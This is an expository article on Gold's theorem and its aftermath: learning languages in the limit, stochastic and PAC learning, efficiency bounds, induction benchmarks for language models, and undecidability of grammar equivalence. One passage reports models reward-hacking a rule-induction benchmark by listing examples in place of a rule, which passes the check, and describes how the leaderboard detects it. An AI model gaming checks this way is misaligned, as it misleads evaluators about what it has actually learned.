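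That claim is false, as a counterexample in Clark's *Unsupervised Language Acquisition* (2001) shows. Suppose the only two candidate languages are all strings of a's and the strings of a's of even length. If the target is the even-length language, the learner might wrongly guess the larger one, but it can avoid this by guessing the even-length language until an odd-length string appears. Many practical algorithms start from an overly general guess and shrink it. Clark also cites a parallel from Bart Geurts. Most people know that there are no three-legged animals, although nobody has shown them a negative example, and it would be absurd to conclude that they were born knowing it.

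Some linguists have proposed that children avoid the problem by always guessing the smallest language that fits what they have heard. A child who managed this would never say "goed", but would be a less capable learner in some cases. Lange and colleagues call a learner conservative if it changes its guess only when an example contradicts it. A conservative learner that succeeds on a class never guesses a language strictly larger than the target. However, there is a class that some learner can identify from text but no conservative learner can. Learners of such a class sometimes have to guess too large a language and then abandon that guess without being corrected, much as children do.

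Jesse Prinz suggested that children might withdraw by predicting what adults will say and counting failed predictions against the rule behind them. Johnson replies that the theorem also covers such children. This is correct, because a sentence can first appear in a text after the child has ruled it out. But the reply depends on allowing every possible text, including those that would mislead this particular child.

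Hirsh-Pasek and Golinkoff also objected that Gold's learner receives bare strings of words, whereas a child can also use tone of voice, the situation and other people's behaviour. Johnson answers that a "string" can include a description of all these. This keeps the theorem true for richer input but gives less support to the argument about children, because adding meanings to the strings changes the languages, and the new class may have tell-tales even if the class of bare strings does not. In the extreme case, if every sentence came with the name of its language, one example would be enough to identify the language.

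The requirement that a learner succeed on every text is the weakest part of the argument. In real life, a deceptive text would begin with parents repeating one sentence until their child concluded that the language had no others. They would then repeat a second sentence until the child concluded that there were exactly two. Nobody has tested whether a child could learn English this way.

Johnson distinguishes classes that are identifiable in Gold's sense from classes that are "acquirable". A class is acquirable, roughly, if almost any normal child in almost any normal surroundings would learn any language in it, or something close enough, between the ages of one and five. A class can be identifiable without being acquirable, because identification allows unlimited time and needs only one successful learner, which may be nothing like a child. A class can also be acquirable without being identifiable,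 because identification demands exact success on every text, while acquisition only has to work in normal surroundings and tolerates small differences.

The argument needs "learnable" to mean both acquirable and identifiable. Its claim that children succeed rests on the everyday observation that human languages are acquirable, while its claim that an unrestricted child must fail rests on Gold's theorem, which is about which classes are identifiable, so no single meaning supports both claims. Johnson compares this to Gödel's proof that no accurate calculator can compute every arithmetical truth, which has never caused anyone trouble with an actual calculator.

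Alves (2021), in *Language Learnability in the Limit for General Metrics*, does not require the learner's final guess to be exactly right, only that its guesses come arbitrarily close to the target by some chosen measure of distance between languages. For a superfinite class, this is possible only if a growing chain of languages always comes arbitrarily close to its union. Alves associates this condition with measures that only count strings, considers such measures irrelevant to how people acquire language, and concludes that Gold's theorem still largely applies to cognitive science.

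That conclusion seems too strong. A measure that weights each string by how often people use it also meets the requirement, because very long strings then contribute almost nothing to the distance, and frequency of use is relevant to how people learn. The problem with such a measure is that it is too lenient, since a learner that only memorizes what it hears comes arbitrarily close to any language without ever producing a new sentence.

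### Examples drawn at random

Text from a real source has frequencies, which Gold's definition ignores. If examples arrive at random, a learner can treat the absence of a string as evidence. Suppose the target is {ε, ab}, with both strings equally likely, and a rival hypothesis is a^n b^n, with probability 1/2 for ε, 1/4 for ab, 1/8 for aabb and so on. Each ab is twice as probable under the target as under the rival. After 40 examples, 20 of them ab, the data are about a million times more probable under the target. The learner then has good reason to drop a^n b^n, even though every string seen so far belongs to it.

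Horning turned this idea into a theorem in 1969. His learner chooses from a list of stochastic grammars, whose rules have probabilities, so that each grammar assigns a probability to every string. Each grammar also has a prior probability of being the right one, and the list runs roughly from the most to the least probable. The examples are independent draws from the target grammar's distribution. After each example the learner does the following:

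1. It finds the first grammar on the list that can generate all the examples and multiplies that grammar's prior by the probability it gives to the sample. Call the product δ.
2. It discards every grammar with a prior below δ. None of these can do better, because the probability of a sample is never more than 1, and only finitely many grammars remain.
3. It computes the same product for each remaining grammar and guesses the one with the largest.

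Horning proved that as the sample grows, the probability of guessing any grammar other than the best one for the target shrinks to zero. The best grammar is the one with the highest prior among those with exactly the target's distribution. Horning's result holds for context-free grammars, which no learner can identify from arbitrary texts. Misleading samples still exist, but their total probability becomes negligible.

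Horning's result as stated allows the learner to keep changing its guess occasionally. Clark presents a version closer to Gold's criterion, in which the learner settles permanently on a correct guess with probability one. The proof uses a lemma from probability theory: if the probabilities of an error at each step have a finite sum, then with probability one only finitely many errors occur. Clark concludes that nearly all classes of interest to linguists are learnable in this sense if the source of the examples has stable long-run frequencies, an assumption Clark considers quite weak.

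Stable frequencies alone are not enough, however. *Differentially Private Language Generation and Identification in the Limit* (Mehrotra, Yu and colleagues, 2026) cites a 1988 result of Angluin's for examples drawn independently from a fixed distribution that gives positive probability to every string in the target language and to no others. If the learner knows nothing more about the distribution, a class is identifiable if and only if it meets the tell-tale condition, so drawing the examples at random makes no further classes learnable.

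We can see why by building a random version of the deceptive text for any learner that identifies every finite language from random examples, whatever their distribution. We choose a distribution on a^n b^n that gives ε nearly all the probability, ab nearly all of what is left, aabb nearly all of what is left after that, and so on. If the probabilities fall steeply enough for this particular learner, it will very likely have guessed {ε} before anything else appears, {ε, ab} before aabb appears, and so on for longer strings, so with probability one its guesses never settle.

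Horning's learner avoids this because it has a list of the possible distributions and can compute the probability that each one gives to a string. The result depends mainly on this assumption. Horning notes that one can choose the priors almost arbitrarily without affecting the result in the limit. The examples need not be independent either, as long as their relative frequencies converge in the right way.

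A learner can succeed without knowing the full distribution. Kapur and Bilardi (1992), in *Language Learning from Stochastic Input*, assume only that the learner can compute a lower bound on the probability of any given string in any given language. Suppose a string has a probability of at least one in a thousand under some hypothesis. If the hypothesis is right, the probability that the string is missing from 10,000 independent examples is below one in 20,000, so its absence is strong evidence against the hypothesis. Kapur and Bilardi also give a version for strings whose probabilities rise or fall steadily along a known ordering.

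Children may well have expectations of this kind. "Walk" and "walked" are both common, and so are "kick" and "kicked". A child who expects the same of "go" and "goed" will notice that "goed" hardly ever turns up. Shafer thinks this is probably part of how children stop saying "goed". This explanation requires some expectation about frequencies, but children could get that from other verbs rather than from innate knowledge of grammar.

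### What follows for language models

A training procedure, together with a rule for deciding which strings the trained network accepts, is a function from examples to languages. By Gold's theorem, no such procedure identifies every regular language from every text. Mehrotra and colleagues, motivated by language models, start from this limitation. They say that identification is impossible for most nontrivial classes, but that the weaker goal of generating new valid strings is achievable for every class whose languages one can list.

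Gold's theorem does not show that a language model cannot learn English grammar from text. One reason is that a network with a fixed number of weights, each stored in a fixed number of bits, has only finitely many possible settings. With a fixed rule for reading off the language, it can represent only finitely many languages, and every finite class has tell-tales. A language's tell-tale can be built by taking, for each proper subset of it in the class, one string that the subset lacks. Gold's theorem therefore applies only to a series of ever larger networks, not to a network of fixed size. This is limited reassurance, because the number of settings is astronomical, the network may not be able to represent the right language, and training may not find that language even if it can.

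Training on next-symbol prediction also uses frequencies. The probabilities of all strings add up to at most one, so a network that gives probability to strings that never occur has less left for those that do. A guess that is too large therefore scores worse even though no example contradicts it, as in Horning's comparison of grammars. But Horning's proof does not carry over to neural networks. His learner compares every grammar that could still turn out to be the best, while training adjusts a single set of weights step by step and can end with a poor solution.

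Real training data are not texts in Gold's sense either. They contain errors such as misspellings, which a text excludes, and some corrections. For example, Shafer's lecture notes mark "Don't giggle me" as wrong with an asterisk and give the correct form. Developers also commonly train models further on human ratings of the models' answers, which resembles learning from an informant more than from a text.

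For models trained on private data, which classes can be identified can depend heavily on whether the examples are random. Mehrotra and colleagues study learners that satisfy differential privacy, meaning that changing any one example barely changes the probability of any output. On arbitrary texts, such a learner cannot identify even the pair of languages in Clark's example, the even-length strings of a's and all strings of a's. The same holds for any two languages that share infinitely many strings if one has only finitely many strings outside the other. When the examples are random, privacy rules out no further classes, and the tell-tale condition again determines which ones a learner can identify.

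Language models also bear on the dispute about innate knowledge. Clark argued in 2001 that the obvious way to refute the claim that children need innate grammar is to present an algorithm that learns a reasonable grammar from as much data as a child gets. Large language models show that a general training method can produce mostly grammatical English, but they learn from far more language than any child hears. Johnson cites an estimate that a child has acquired its language after about 4.3 million sentences. Experiments are needed to find out whether a general method can do as well with that many. Gold's theorem cannot help answer this question because it does not take the number of examples into account.

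## The missing bounds on time, data and errors

Gold's definition does not limit how long the learner may take to reach its final guess, how much data and computation it may use before then, or how many wrong guesses it may make. In the Cambridge lecture notes *Formal Models of Language*, Buttery (2018) contrasts such a learner with children, who hear a limited number of sentences and have limited computing power.

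### What an observer can find out

Under Gold's criterion, a learner succeeds if it outputs nonsense for its first 10^100 examples and then switches permanently to a correct grammar, while a learner fails if it has a correct grammar from the tenth example to the 10^100th but keeps changing its grammar forever after that. A machine that had read a billion examples per second since the Big Bang would not yet have reached its 10^27th, so anyone comparing the two learners would see only nonsense from the first and, from the tenth example onwards, only a correct grammar from the second.

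Smaller numbers would not help, because any finite record of guesses is compatible with both success and failure. An observer would have to watch forever either to confirm success, by seeing that the guesses never change again, or to refute it, by seeing them change infinitely often. Convergence is harder to check than halting in this respect, since an observer who waits long enough will see a halting program halt.

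A proof can show whether a learner succeeds in the limit, which observation cannot. For example, we know that identification by enumeration succeeds because we can reason about its instructions. The criterion is therefore useful for learners that someone can prove theorems about, but nearly useless for testing a learner that we can only observe.

Researchers have therefore tried to add bounds to the definition. The survey chapter *Efficiency in the identification in the limit learning paradigm*, written nearly fifty years after Gold's article, still describes the best way to do this as an open problem.

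### Time for each guess

Leonard Pitt pointed out in 1989 that a learner can meet a polynomial limit on the time it spends on each guess just by putting off its work. The limit, an obvious one to propose, is a polynomial in the total length of the examples so far. A polynomial such as n² or n³ grows far more slowly than an exponential such as 2^n, and computer scientists generally treat polynomial time as the mark of a practical algorithm.

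Suppose a learner M needs 2^k steps to compute its k-th guess. A slowed version of M runs only 1,000 steps of M's computation per example, stores the examples it hasn't processed, and repeats its last finished guess in the meantime. If M settles on the right grammar at its 40th guess, the slowed version must first run about 2.2 trillion steps, so it settles after about 2.2 billion examples. It spends very little time on each guess and still identifies everything M identifies. According to Hokkaido University's *Complexity of Learning*, an online exposition, a simulation of this kind always reduces the time per guess to linear, but generally converges later.

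One could instead require the total time up to the final guess to be polynomial, but one must then choose the quantity it is polynomial in. If the limit depends on the total length of the examples seen, a learner can put off its computation until it has seen enough data for the limit to allow it. If the limit depends on the size of the smallest grammar for the target, no learner can meet it in the worst case, since a text may begin with a billion copies of the same uninformative string. Researchers at Hokkaido University conclude that average behaviour would be a more practical measure, which requires some assumption about how the examples arise.

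Another remedy is to require that every guess fit all the data so far. The lazy learner would then violate the requirement whenever a new example contradicted the old guess it was repeating. *Consistent Polynominal Identification in the Limit* calls this the first natural condition under which limiting the time per guess narrows what can be learned. The paper also shows that the gap between consistent and inconsistent learners for the same problem can be arbitrarily large.

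But even this remedy fails for DFAs. A lazy learner can keep its old DFA, attach a table of all the examples that the DFA gets wrong, and combine the two into a somewhat larger DFA that fits the data. Once M's final DFA is ready, the table is empty and the learner has converged. The condition is more restrictive when the guesses are arbitrary programs, because the learner then has no general way to find out which examples its guess gets wrong.

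### Changes of mind and errors

Another measure is how often the learner changes its guess. Suppose a chain of languages contains all strings of a's up to length 0, up to length 1, and so on up to length m. A learner that always guesses the smallest language that fits changes its guess at most m times. No learner can guarantee fewer changes, because a text can repeat the empty string ε until the learner guesses {ε}, then add a until it guesses {ε, a}, and continue up the chain. Each additional change allowed therefore makes more classes learnable. Hokkaido University states this result for every infinite domain. If the learner may wait before its first guess, learning with zero changes is finite identification. No fixed number of changes is enough for the class of all finite languages, because it contains chains of every length.

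Sometimes a learner can bound the number of times it will change its hypothesis only after it has seen some data. For example, no fixed bound works for the whole class of pattern languages, in which each variable stands for a non-empty string. But a pattern is never longer than a string that matches it, so one string from the language leaves only finitely many candidates, and the learner can then bound how many changes it may still make. *The Inclusion Depth of Pattern Languages* (2026) poses an open problem about the worst-case number of changes for this class.

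A limit on the number of changes still allows them to come arbitrarily late. A learner that may change its mind once can do so at the 10^100th example. An observer knows that the learner has finished only when it has used its last permitted change, and on many texts it never needs that change.

Pitt proposed combining the limit on time per guess with a limit on errors. An error occurs when the learner's current guess gets the next example wrong, and the number of errors must be at most a polynomial in the size of the target's description. This stops a learner from repeating a bad guess while it receives informative examples. But the definition turned out to be too strict. In *On Polynomial-Time Learnability in the Limit of Strictly Deterministic Automata*, Yokomori (1995) reported that DFAs do not meet it and knew of no non-trivial class that did.

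For DFAs, the limit is hard to meet even when the learner has enough information. There are about 10^23 ways to build a DFA with ten states over two symbols (10^20 transition tables times 2^10 choices of accepting states). A learner with an informant could predict each label by a majority vote among all the DFAs that still fit the data. Each wrong prediction would eliminate at least half of them, so the learner would make at most 76 errors. But it would have to check an astronomical number of DFAs, and the language defined by the majority vote is generally not the language of a small DFA.

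With text, the situation is worse. Yokomori proves that no learner can meet the limit on any class that contains an infinite descending chain of languages, each strictly inside the one before. For instance, let the k-th language consist of all strings of at least k a's:

1. Present strings of 1,000 or more a's until the learner guesses "at least 1,000".
2. Present a string of 999 a's, which is an error for that guess, and continue with strings of 999 or more until the learner guesses "at least 999".
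3. Go on in this way down to zero.

The learner has made 1,000 errors, and the target is the language of all strings of a's, which a DFA with a single state accepts. The same construction works with a million in place of 1,000, so the size of the target does not limit the number of errors.

Yokomori solves this by letting the limit also depend on the length of the longest example so far. With this change, the class of strictly deterministic automata becomes learnable in polynomial time. In these automata, each transition is labelled with a whole string, each label occurs only once, and no two labels begin with the same symbol. They can handle sentences such as "she is very very happy", with a loop for the repeated word. The number of errors Yokomori's algorithm makes is at most proportional to the size of the automaton times the length of the longest example.

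The revised definition still lets a learner delay. When learning from text, the learner can guess "all strings" while it works, and this guess never counts as an error because no example contradicts it. Yokomori also gives a stricter version that prevents this by requiring every guess to be contained in the target language. The algorithm for strictly deterministic automata satisfies this version too.

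### Samples that are enough

A different approach is to ask how much data a learner needs if the data are well chosen. *Characteristic Sets for Polynomial Grammatical Inference* (de la Higuera, 1997) used this idea in a definition that is now standard in the field. Given any labelled sample, the learner must compute a guess that fits it in polynomial time. Each grammar must also have a characteristic sample, which is a set of labelled strings from which the learner guesses correctly, even when other correctly labelled strings are added. The total length of the strings in this sample must be at most polynomial in the size of the grammar.

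DFAs meet this definition. For example, a learner can assume that two prefixes lead to the same state unless the data show a difference. For the language of even-length strings of a's, the examples ε (in), a (out) and aa (in) are enough. Since ε is in the language and a is not, they must lead to different states. Nothing in the data separates aa from ε, so the learner assigns them the same state and builds the correct two-state machine.

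In general, the sample needs a string leading to each state, those same strings extended by each symbol, and enough endings to tell the states apart. For a DFA with ten states over two symbols, 21 beginnings and nine endings suffice. Joining each beginning to each ending gives at most 189 labelled strings, none longer than 18 symbols.

The three examples for even length also fit the finite language {ε, aa}. They determine the even-length language only for a learner that merges states in this way, and if the target is {ε, aa}, that learner needs a further example such as aaaa (out) to correct itself. The learner cannot tell whether such an example is still to come, and an informant may present it arbitrarily late. Characteristic samples therefore limit the data a learner needs from a helpful teacher, but not how long it may take to converge on an arbitrary informant. A learner that is given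 the maximum number of states can work out which strings to wait for.

de la Higuera proves that context-free grammars do not meet the definition. One reason is that a short grammar can describe a very long string. Take the rules S → A₁A₁, A₁ → A₂A₂ and so on to A₂₉ → A₃₀A₃₀, followed by A₃₀ → a. These 31 rules generate exactly one string, which consists of more than a billion a's. Without that string, no sample can distinguish this language from the empty one. Each further rule doubles the string's length, so no polynomial in the size of the grammar can keep up.

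Nondeterministic finite automata are not efficiently learnable either. Such a machine may have several possible next states, and it accepts a string if at least one path ends in an accepting state. These automata describe exactly the regular languages, as DFAs do, but sometimes with exponentially fewer states. The regular languages are therefore efficiently learnable when described by DFAs but not when described by nondeterministic automata. Gold's criterion is far less sensitive to the choice of description, since a learner can always translate its final guess from one kind of machine into the other.

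Some context-free languages are more tractable. In *Polynomial Identification in the Limit of Substitutable Context-free Languages*, Clark and Eyraud (2007) study languages in which two strings that can replace each other in one context can do so in every context. They show that this class has polynomial characteristic samples even when the learner sees only positive examples. English is not in this class, because "Mary" and "quickly" can both follow "she ate", but only "Mary" can come before "is tall".

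The measure of size also matters here. Eyraud and Heinz note that the sample for Clark and Eyraud's algorithm need not be polynomial in the size of the grammar, but is polynomial in the size of the smallest structurally complete set, a set of strings that together use every rule. This seems a fairer standard. With the 31 rules above, any such set contains the string of a billion a's, so a learner should not be faulted for having to read it.

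### Finding the smallest automaton

A natural way to learn a DFA from labelled strings is to look for the smallest one that fits. This amounts to enumeration in order of size, so it identifies the regular languages from an informant. But Gold proved in 1978 that the search is NP-hard. A fast algorithm for it would give fast algorithms for thousands of other problems, such as scheduling and route planning, that have no known fast algorithm.

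Accepting a DFA that is only fairly small does not help either. Pitt and Manfred Warmuth proved in a 1993 article that, unless P = NP, no polynomial-time algorithm can always find a DFA that fits the data and whose size is at most a fixed power of the smallest. So if the smallest has k states, an efficient algorithm cannot guarantee one with at most k² states, or even k^100.

This is compatible with DFAs having small characteristic samples. When the data include a characteristic sample, merging states leads quickly to the right machine. The problem is hard when the data leave important distinctions open and the learner must still find the smallest DFA that fits them. A learner with a fixed data set cannot wait for more data to settle those distinctions, as a learner in Gold's setting can.

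### Probably approximately correct learning

Valiant's definition of probably approximately correct (PAC) learning starts from a fixed data set. A source draws strings independently from a fixed distribution unknown to the learner and labels each one as in or out of the target. One chooses a small tolerable error ε and a small tolerable risk δ. After m examples, where m does not depend on the distribution, the learner must, with probability at least 1 − δ, output a hypothesis that mislabels a new string from the same source with probability at most ε.

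For a finite set of hypotheses H that contains the target, a short argument gives a sufficient m. A hypothesis with an error above ε fits all m examples with probability at most (1 − ε)^m, which is less than e^(−εm). The probability that any such hypothesis fits them all is therefore less than |H| · e^(−εm). This is at most δ if

m ≥ (ln |H| + ln(1/δ)) / ε

There are about 10^23 DFAs with ten states over two symbols, so ln |H| is about 53.0. If ε and δ are both 0.01, ln(1/δ) is about 4.6, and 5,759 examples are enough. With probability at least 99%, any ten-state DFA that fits them all will be right on at least 99% of new strings. That is about thirty times as many examples as a helpful teacher would need, but they can come from any source.

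A PAC learner must thus succeed within a bounded number of examples, and one can also test its hypothesis. If the hypothesis has an error above 1%, the probability that it labels all of 459 fresh examples correctly is below 1%. No finite test can provide a comparable check that a learner has met Gold's criterion.

PAC learning obtains its bounds by not requiring the hypothesis to be exactly right. Suppose the source produces strings of the form a^n b^n, with each n half as likely as the one before, mixed with strings outside the language. A hypothesis that accepts a^n b^n only up to n = 20 will be wrong on fewer than one in a million examples. It is excellent by the PAC standard but would fail Gold's, because it describes only a finite part of the language. The PAC guarantee also holds only for the source that supplied the data, so it does not cover a user who presents longer strings.

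The deadline also depends on the limit of ten states. Without that limit, some DFA fits any labelling of any finite set of strings, so no single number of examples is enough for the whole class. The calculation also gives no method for finding a DFA that fits, which is the NP-hard problem again. Michael Kearns and Valiant showed in 1989 that, if certain widely used cryptographic assumptions hold, no polynomial-time algorithm can PAC-learn DFAs on every distribution, even if its hypothesis need not be a DFA. But *Learning Algorithms in the Limit* (Papazov and Flammarion, 2025) cites a 2001 result that finite-state machines are PAC-learnable under "simple" distributions, roughly those in which strings with short descriptions are likely to turn up.

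### Rates of identification

Recent work keeps Gold's demand for exactness but draws the examples at random and studies how fast the probability of a wrong guess falls. Kalavasis, Mehrotra and Velegkas (2024) find in *On the Limits of Language Generation* that if a class meets Angluin's tell-tale condition, a learner that sees only positive examples can make its probability of error fall almost as fast as e^(−n), where n is the number of examples. Classes that fail the condition cannot be identified from random examples at all, so no class is learnable only at a slower rate. The result covers every class whose languages can be listed with an algorithm for testing membership, except trivial classes in which a single example identifies the language.

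An exponential bound on the error has the form C · e^(−cn), or very nearly, where n is the number of examples. The constants C and c may depend on the unknown distribution, so the bound doesn't fix in advance how many examples the learner needs. In Clark's example, the learner guesses the even-length strings of a's until an odd-length one appears. If the target is all strings of a's and odd-length strings have total probability p, the learner is still wrong after n examples with probability (1 − p)^n, which falls exponentially for every p. But if p is one in a million, the learner still has a 37% chance of being wrong after a million examples, and it has no way of knowing p. The late learner of the thought experiment would also be compatible with an exponential rate if c were small enough.

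Real data need not come from any language in the class. Høgsgaard and Pabbaraju (2026), in *Agnostic Language Identification and Generation*, therefore let the distribution be arbitrary and ask the learner for the language that covers as much of it as possible. If some language in the class achieves the best possible coverage, the learner's expected shortfall can again fall almost exponentially, but if languages in the class only approach it, convergence can be arbitrarily slow. This can happen with the bounded versions of a^n b^n when the data come from the whole of a^n b^n. Raising the bound always covers more of the data but never all of it, and for any learner one can imagine a source whose rare long strings lie beyond its current guess.

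This goal is also easier than it looks, because a learner that always guesses "all strings" covers everything. Høgsgaard and Pabbaraju therefore study a stricter goal, in which no smaller language in the class may do equally well. A learner can reach it almost exponentially fast if the data can contain a complete tell-tale of one of the best languages. They also construct a class on which any deterministic learner that handles every distribution meeting this condition has an error probability close to one half, infinitely often, on some distribution that doesn't meet it.

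### Showing the learner how the answer was computed

A learner may also receive more information per example. Gold showed that input–output pairs are not enough to identify all computable functions. Papazov and Flammarion add to each pair a rough upper bound on the number of steps the computation took, and prove that every computable function then becomes learnable in the limit, including functions that are undefined on some inputs. With the bound, the learner can run a candidate program for the permitted time and reject it if no answer appears, whereas without it the learner might wait forever for a program that never stops.

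They also consider a learner that sees every external action of a Turing machine, such as what it writes and where it moves, but not its internal state. Learning the machine then reduces to learning a finite-state machine from its inputs and outputs. This makes more functions learnable, but polynomial characteristic samples still do not exist, even for functions that a machine can compute in time proportional to the length of the input.

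Related work annotates the strings of a language. According to *Contrastive Identification and Generation in the Limit* (2026), Peng and colleagues showed that traces of the accepting machine's computation make classes throughout the Chomsky hierarchy identifiable, with varying tolerance for corrupted data. For a DFA, such a trace might give the state after each symbol, so larger machines would need more kinds of annotation. *Language Identification with Succinct Machine-Independent Traces* proves that a small set of annotation symbols is enough regardless of the number of states. The paper compares these symbols to comments in program code and to the intermediate steps that language models write before answering. These results also concern identification in the limit and don't bound when the learner will succeed.

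### Language models with sufficient data

Characteristic samples make it possible to test a learner on a task that is certain to be solvable. *InductionBench* (Hua, Wong and colleagues, 2025) tests language models in this way. Each task involves a hidden function that rewrites strings, for example by changing a to b whenever it follows b. The functions come from three very simple classes, in which each change depends only on a window of k neighbouring symbols in the input or output. The prompt gives the class, the window size, the alphabet and a characteristic sample, which is enough for a known algorithm to recover the function in polynomial time.

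The model has to write down the rules. Hua and colleagues check whether these rules reproduce all the examples and compare them with the function's shortest set of rules, which is unique. The best model they tested was OpenAI's o3-mini, from early 2025. On functions of the input with a window of two and up to four symbols, its rules reproduced all the examples in 80 to 100% of tasks. With a window of four, they did so in 10 to 70%. The model scored 5.69% on the benchmark's leaderboard, which uses alphabets of five to eight symbols.

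That last figure depends heavily on the scoring. The leaderboard weights tasks by the number of possible windows, so the largest setting counts about 164 times as much as the smallest, and no model solved any task with a window of four. With logarithmic weights, o3-mini scores 33.93%. Each setting has only ten functions, so a score of 10% on a setting means one success.

Hua and colleagues found that more examples made performance worse. Repeating the same examples lowered it only modestly, but with four or five times as many different examples, the share of tasks solved fell almost to zero. The test requires every example to come out right, so some decline is expected because more examples give a nearly correct rule more chances to fail, but a learner that had found the right rule would not be affected.

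These scores are a poor guide to current models. In *MatheMagic* (2025), a test with altered rules of arithmetic, most models did better when they received the rule than when they had to infer it from 512 examples. GPT-5 was an exception, with 87.7% from the examples and 83.7% from the rule. More recent models score highly on ARC-AGI, a set of puzzles in which the solver infers a transformation from a few pairs of coloured grids. ARC Prize's *Results* for November 2026 give OpenAI's GPT-6.2 98.5% on the first version and 95.8% on the second, and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 98.5% and 93.8%. ARC-AGI cannot replace InductionBench, because its examples aren't guaranteed to determine the answer, but these scores make it unlikely that today's best models would do as badly on InductionBench as o3-mini did.

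A model can also score high without generalizing. AIML-TUDA's *Reward Hacking & SLR-Bench Leaderboard* describes models that, when asked for a rule explaining which plants are toxic, list the toxic and the safe plants instead. Such a list passes a check against the examples, but the leaderboard detects it by renaming the plants. InductionBench can detect it by comparing the answer with the function's shortest set of rules. No program could reduce every context-free grammar to a standard form for such a comparison, because that would solve the equivalence problem.

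## Why no algorithm can tell whether two context-free grammars are equivalent

The equivalence problem is to decide whether two given grammars generate the same language. No algorithm can do this correctly for every pair of context-free grammars. Poças, Silva and Vasconcelos (2024), in *Simple Grammar Bisimilarity, with an Application to Session Type Equivalence*, credit this result to a 1961 paper by Yehoshua Bar-Hillel, Micha Perles and Eliahu Shamir. A standard proof shows that such an algorithm would also solve the halting problem, which no algorithm can do.

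### From halting to grammars

The proof begins by writing a computation as a string. A Turing machine works on a row of cells, each holding one symbol. At each step it reads one cell and may rewrite that cell, change its internal state and move one cell left or right. A snapshot lists the contents of the cells and marks the machine's position and state. The record of a halting computation is the string of all its snapshots in order.

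Take a tiny machine that moves right over a's and halts at the first blank. Write A for an a with the machine on it, a hyphen for a blank cell and B for a blank cell with the machine on it. If the machine starts on aa, with one blank cell after it, the record is

/Aa-/aA-/aaB/

All snapshots in a record have the same length, so the first one must include enough blank cells for the whole computation.

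Now choose any machine and any input, and consider the strings that are not records of that machine halting on that input. Each of them has at least one of these defects:

1. It is not a series of snapshots separated by slashes, each with the machine in exactly one place.
2. The first snapshot is not the machine's starting position on the chosen input.
3. The last snapshot does not show the machine halting.
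4. Two neighbouring snapshots have different lengths.
5. Some cell has the wrong content after a step.

A DFA can detect each of the first three defects. The other two require matching positions in neighbouring snapshots, which a context-free grammar can do in the same way as it matches a's with b's in a^n b^n. What a cell contains after a step depends only on what it and its two neighbours contained before. With the tiny machine, for instance, an a directly to the right of A must turn into A. Here are the main rules for generating strings that violate this:

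T → cTd (for all cell symbols c and d)
T → AaV/

V stands for any string of cell symbols. T generates any number of cells, then Aa, the rest of that snapshot, a slash, and the beginning of the next snapshot, with exactly as many cells as came before the A. The grammar then completes the error by adding one arbitrary cell followed by a cell that is not A. It also allows anything before the first of the two snapshots and anything after the error. One such string is /Aa-/Aa-/aaB/, in which the machine fails to move in the first step.

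A cell can be wrong in only finitely many ways, because there are only finitely many combinations of three neighbouring symbols and a wrong result. So finitely many rules cover the fifth defect, and a single grammar G can cover all five. G generates every string except the records of the chosen machine halting on the chosen input. If the machine halts, G's language is missing at least one string. If it runs forever, no such record exists, and G generates all strings.

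A program can build G from the description of the machine and its input. An algorithm that could tell whether a context-free grammar generates all strings would therefore solve the halting problem. So would an algorithm for equivalence, because it could compare G with a grammar that generates all strings, such as the one with the rule S → ε and a rule S → xS for each symbol x.

The proof uses the strings that are not records because a single error disqualifies a string, and a context-free grammar can check for one by comparing a pair of positions. To generate only correct records, the grammar would have to match every cell in every pair of neighbouring snapshots, which it generally cannot do. The proof works even with very restricted context-free grammars. *On the Complexity of Language Membership for Probabilistic Words* (2025) notes that it is undecidable whether a linear grammar, one with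 at most one placeholder on the right of each rule, generates all strings.

### How far a search would have to go

Checking all strings in order of length will eventually reveal any difference between two context-free grammars, but the search never ends if the grammars are equivalent. It could stop if one could calculate, from the two grammars, a length beyond which no first difference can occur. Makarov (2022), in *Why the equivalence problem for unambiguous grammars has not been solved*, points out that such a limit can be computed exactly when equivalence is decidable. It therefore cannot be computed for context-free grammars in general, and for any proposed formula, some pair of grammars first differs beyond the limit it gives.

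The grammar G is an example of how such late differences arise. If the machine runs for a long time before it halts, the shortest string missing from G is also long, because it records the run with at least one symbol per step. One machine with only five states, started on a blank row of cells, halts after 47,176,870 steps. No computable function of a machine's size gives an upper limit on how long it can run before halting. The length of the first difference also matters for training, since shorter examples cannot be used to distinguish the two grammars.

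### A grammar that is wrong about one string

Very late differences don't require a complicated machine. These rules use a single symbol, a:

A₀ → a
A₁ → A₀A₀, A₂ → A₁A₁, and so on up to A₃₀ → A₂₉A₂₉
C₀ → A₀ and C₀ → ε, C₁ → A₁ and C₁ → ε, and so on up to C₂₉
S → C₂₉C₂₈…C₁C₀
S → A₃₀P
P → aP
P → a

Each A generates one string, twice as long as the one before, so A₃₀ generates a string of 2^30 (1,073,741,824) a's. Each C generates either the same string as the A with the same number, or the empty string. Every number from 0 to 2^30 − 1 is a sum of different powers of two, as in binary notation, so the first rule for S generates every string shorter than 2^30. The second rule generates every string longer than 2^30, because it adds at least one a to A₃₀. These 95 rules therefore generate every string of a's except the one of length 2^30.

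This grammar and the grammar for all strings of a's agree on the first billion strings. Even if a tester knew which string to try, the standard parsing algorithm takes time proportional to the cube of the string's length, so checking it would take about 10^27 steps, or 39 billion years at a billion steps per second. Adding three more rules doubles the length of the missing string, so testing up to any fixed length could still miss a difference.

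Yet it is easy to prove that these two grammars differ, and an algorithm can prove it too. A language is bounded if there is a fixed list of strings and every string in the language consists of repetitions of the first, then repetitions of the second, and so on. Any language over one symbol is bounded, and so is a^n b^n. According to *Detecting and Explaining (In-)equivalence of Context-Free Grammars* (Schmellenkamp, Zeume and colleagues, 2024), Seymour Ginsburg and Edwin Spanier showed that equivalence is decidable whenever at least one of the two context-free grammars describes a bounded language. The algorithm turns each grammar into a formula about the numbers of repetitions. These formulas use only addition and comparison, and a known procedure can decide whether two of them are equivalent. For these two grammars, one formula allows every length and the other allows every length except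 2^30.

The example shows how weak testing is, but it doesn't show that this pair is undecidable. No single pair can be undecidable, because either a program that always answers "yes" or one that always answers "no" will be right about it.

### Where equivalence stops being decidable

One can compare two DFAs by running both on the same string and tracking the pair of states they are in. If each DFA has ten states, there are only 100 possible pairs. The languages differ exactly when some string leads to a pair in which only one state accepts. The shortest such string never repeats a pair, so if the languages differ, they differ on a string of fewer than 100 symbols.

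The table shows what happens with more powerful descriptions.

| Descriptions compared | Equivalence | Difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| DFAs | decidable | polynomial time |
| Unambiguous finite automata | decidable | polynomial time |
| Nondeterministic finite automata | decidable | PSPACE-complete |
| Simple grammars | decidable | polynomial time |
| Deterministic pushdown automata | decidable | known algorithms may take a tower of exponentials |
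| Any context-free grammar and one for a bounded language | decidable | NEXPTIME-hard |
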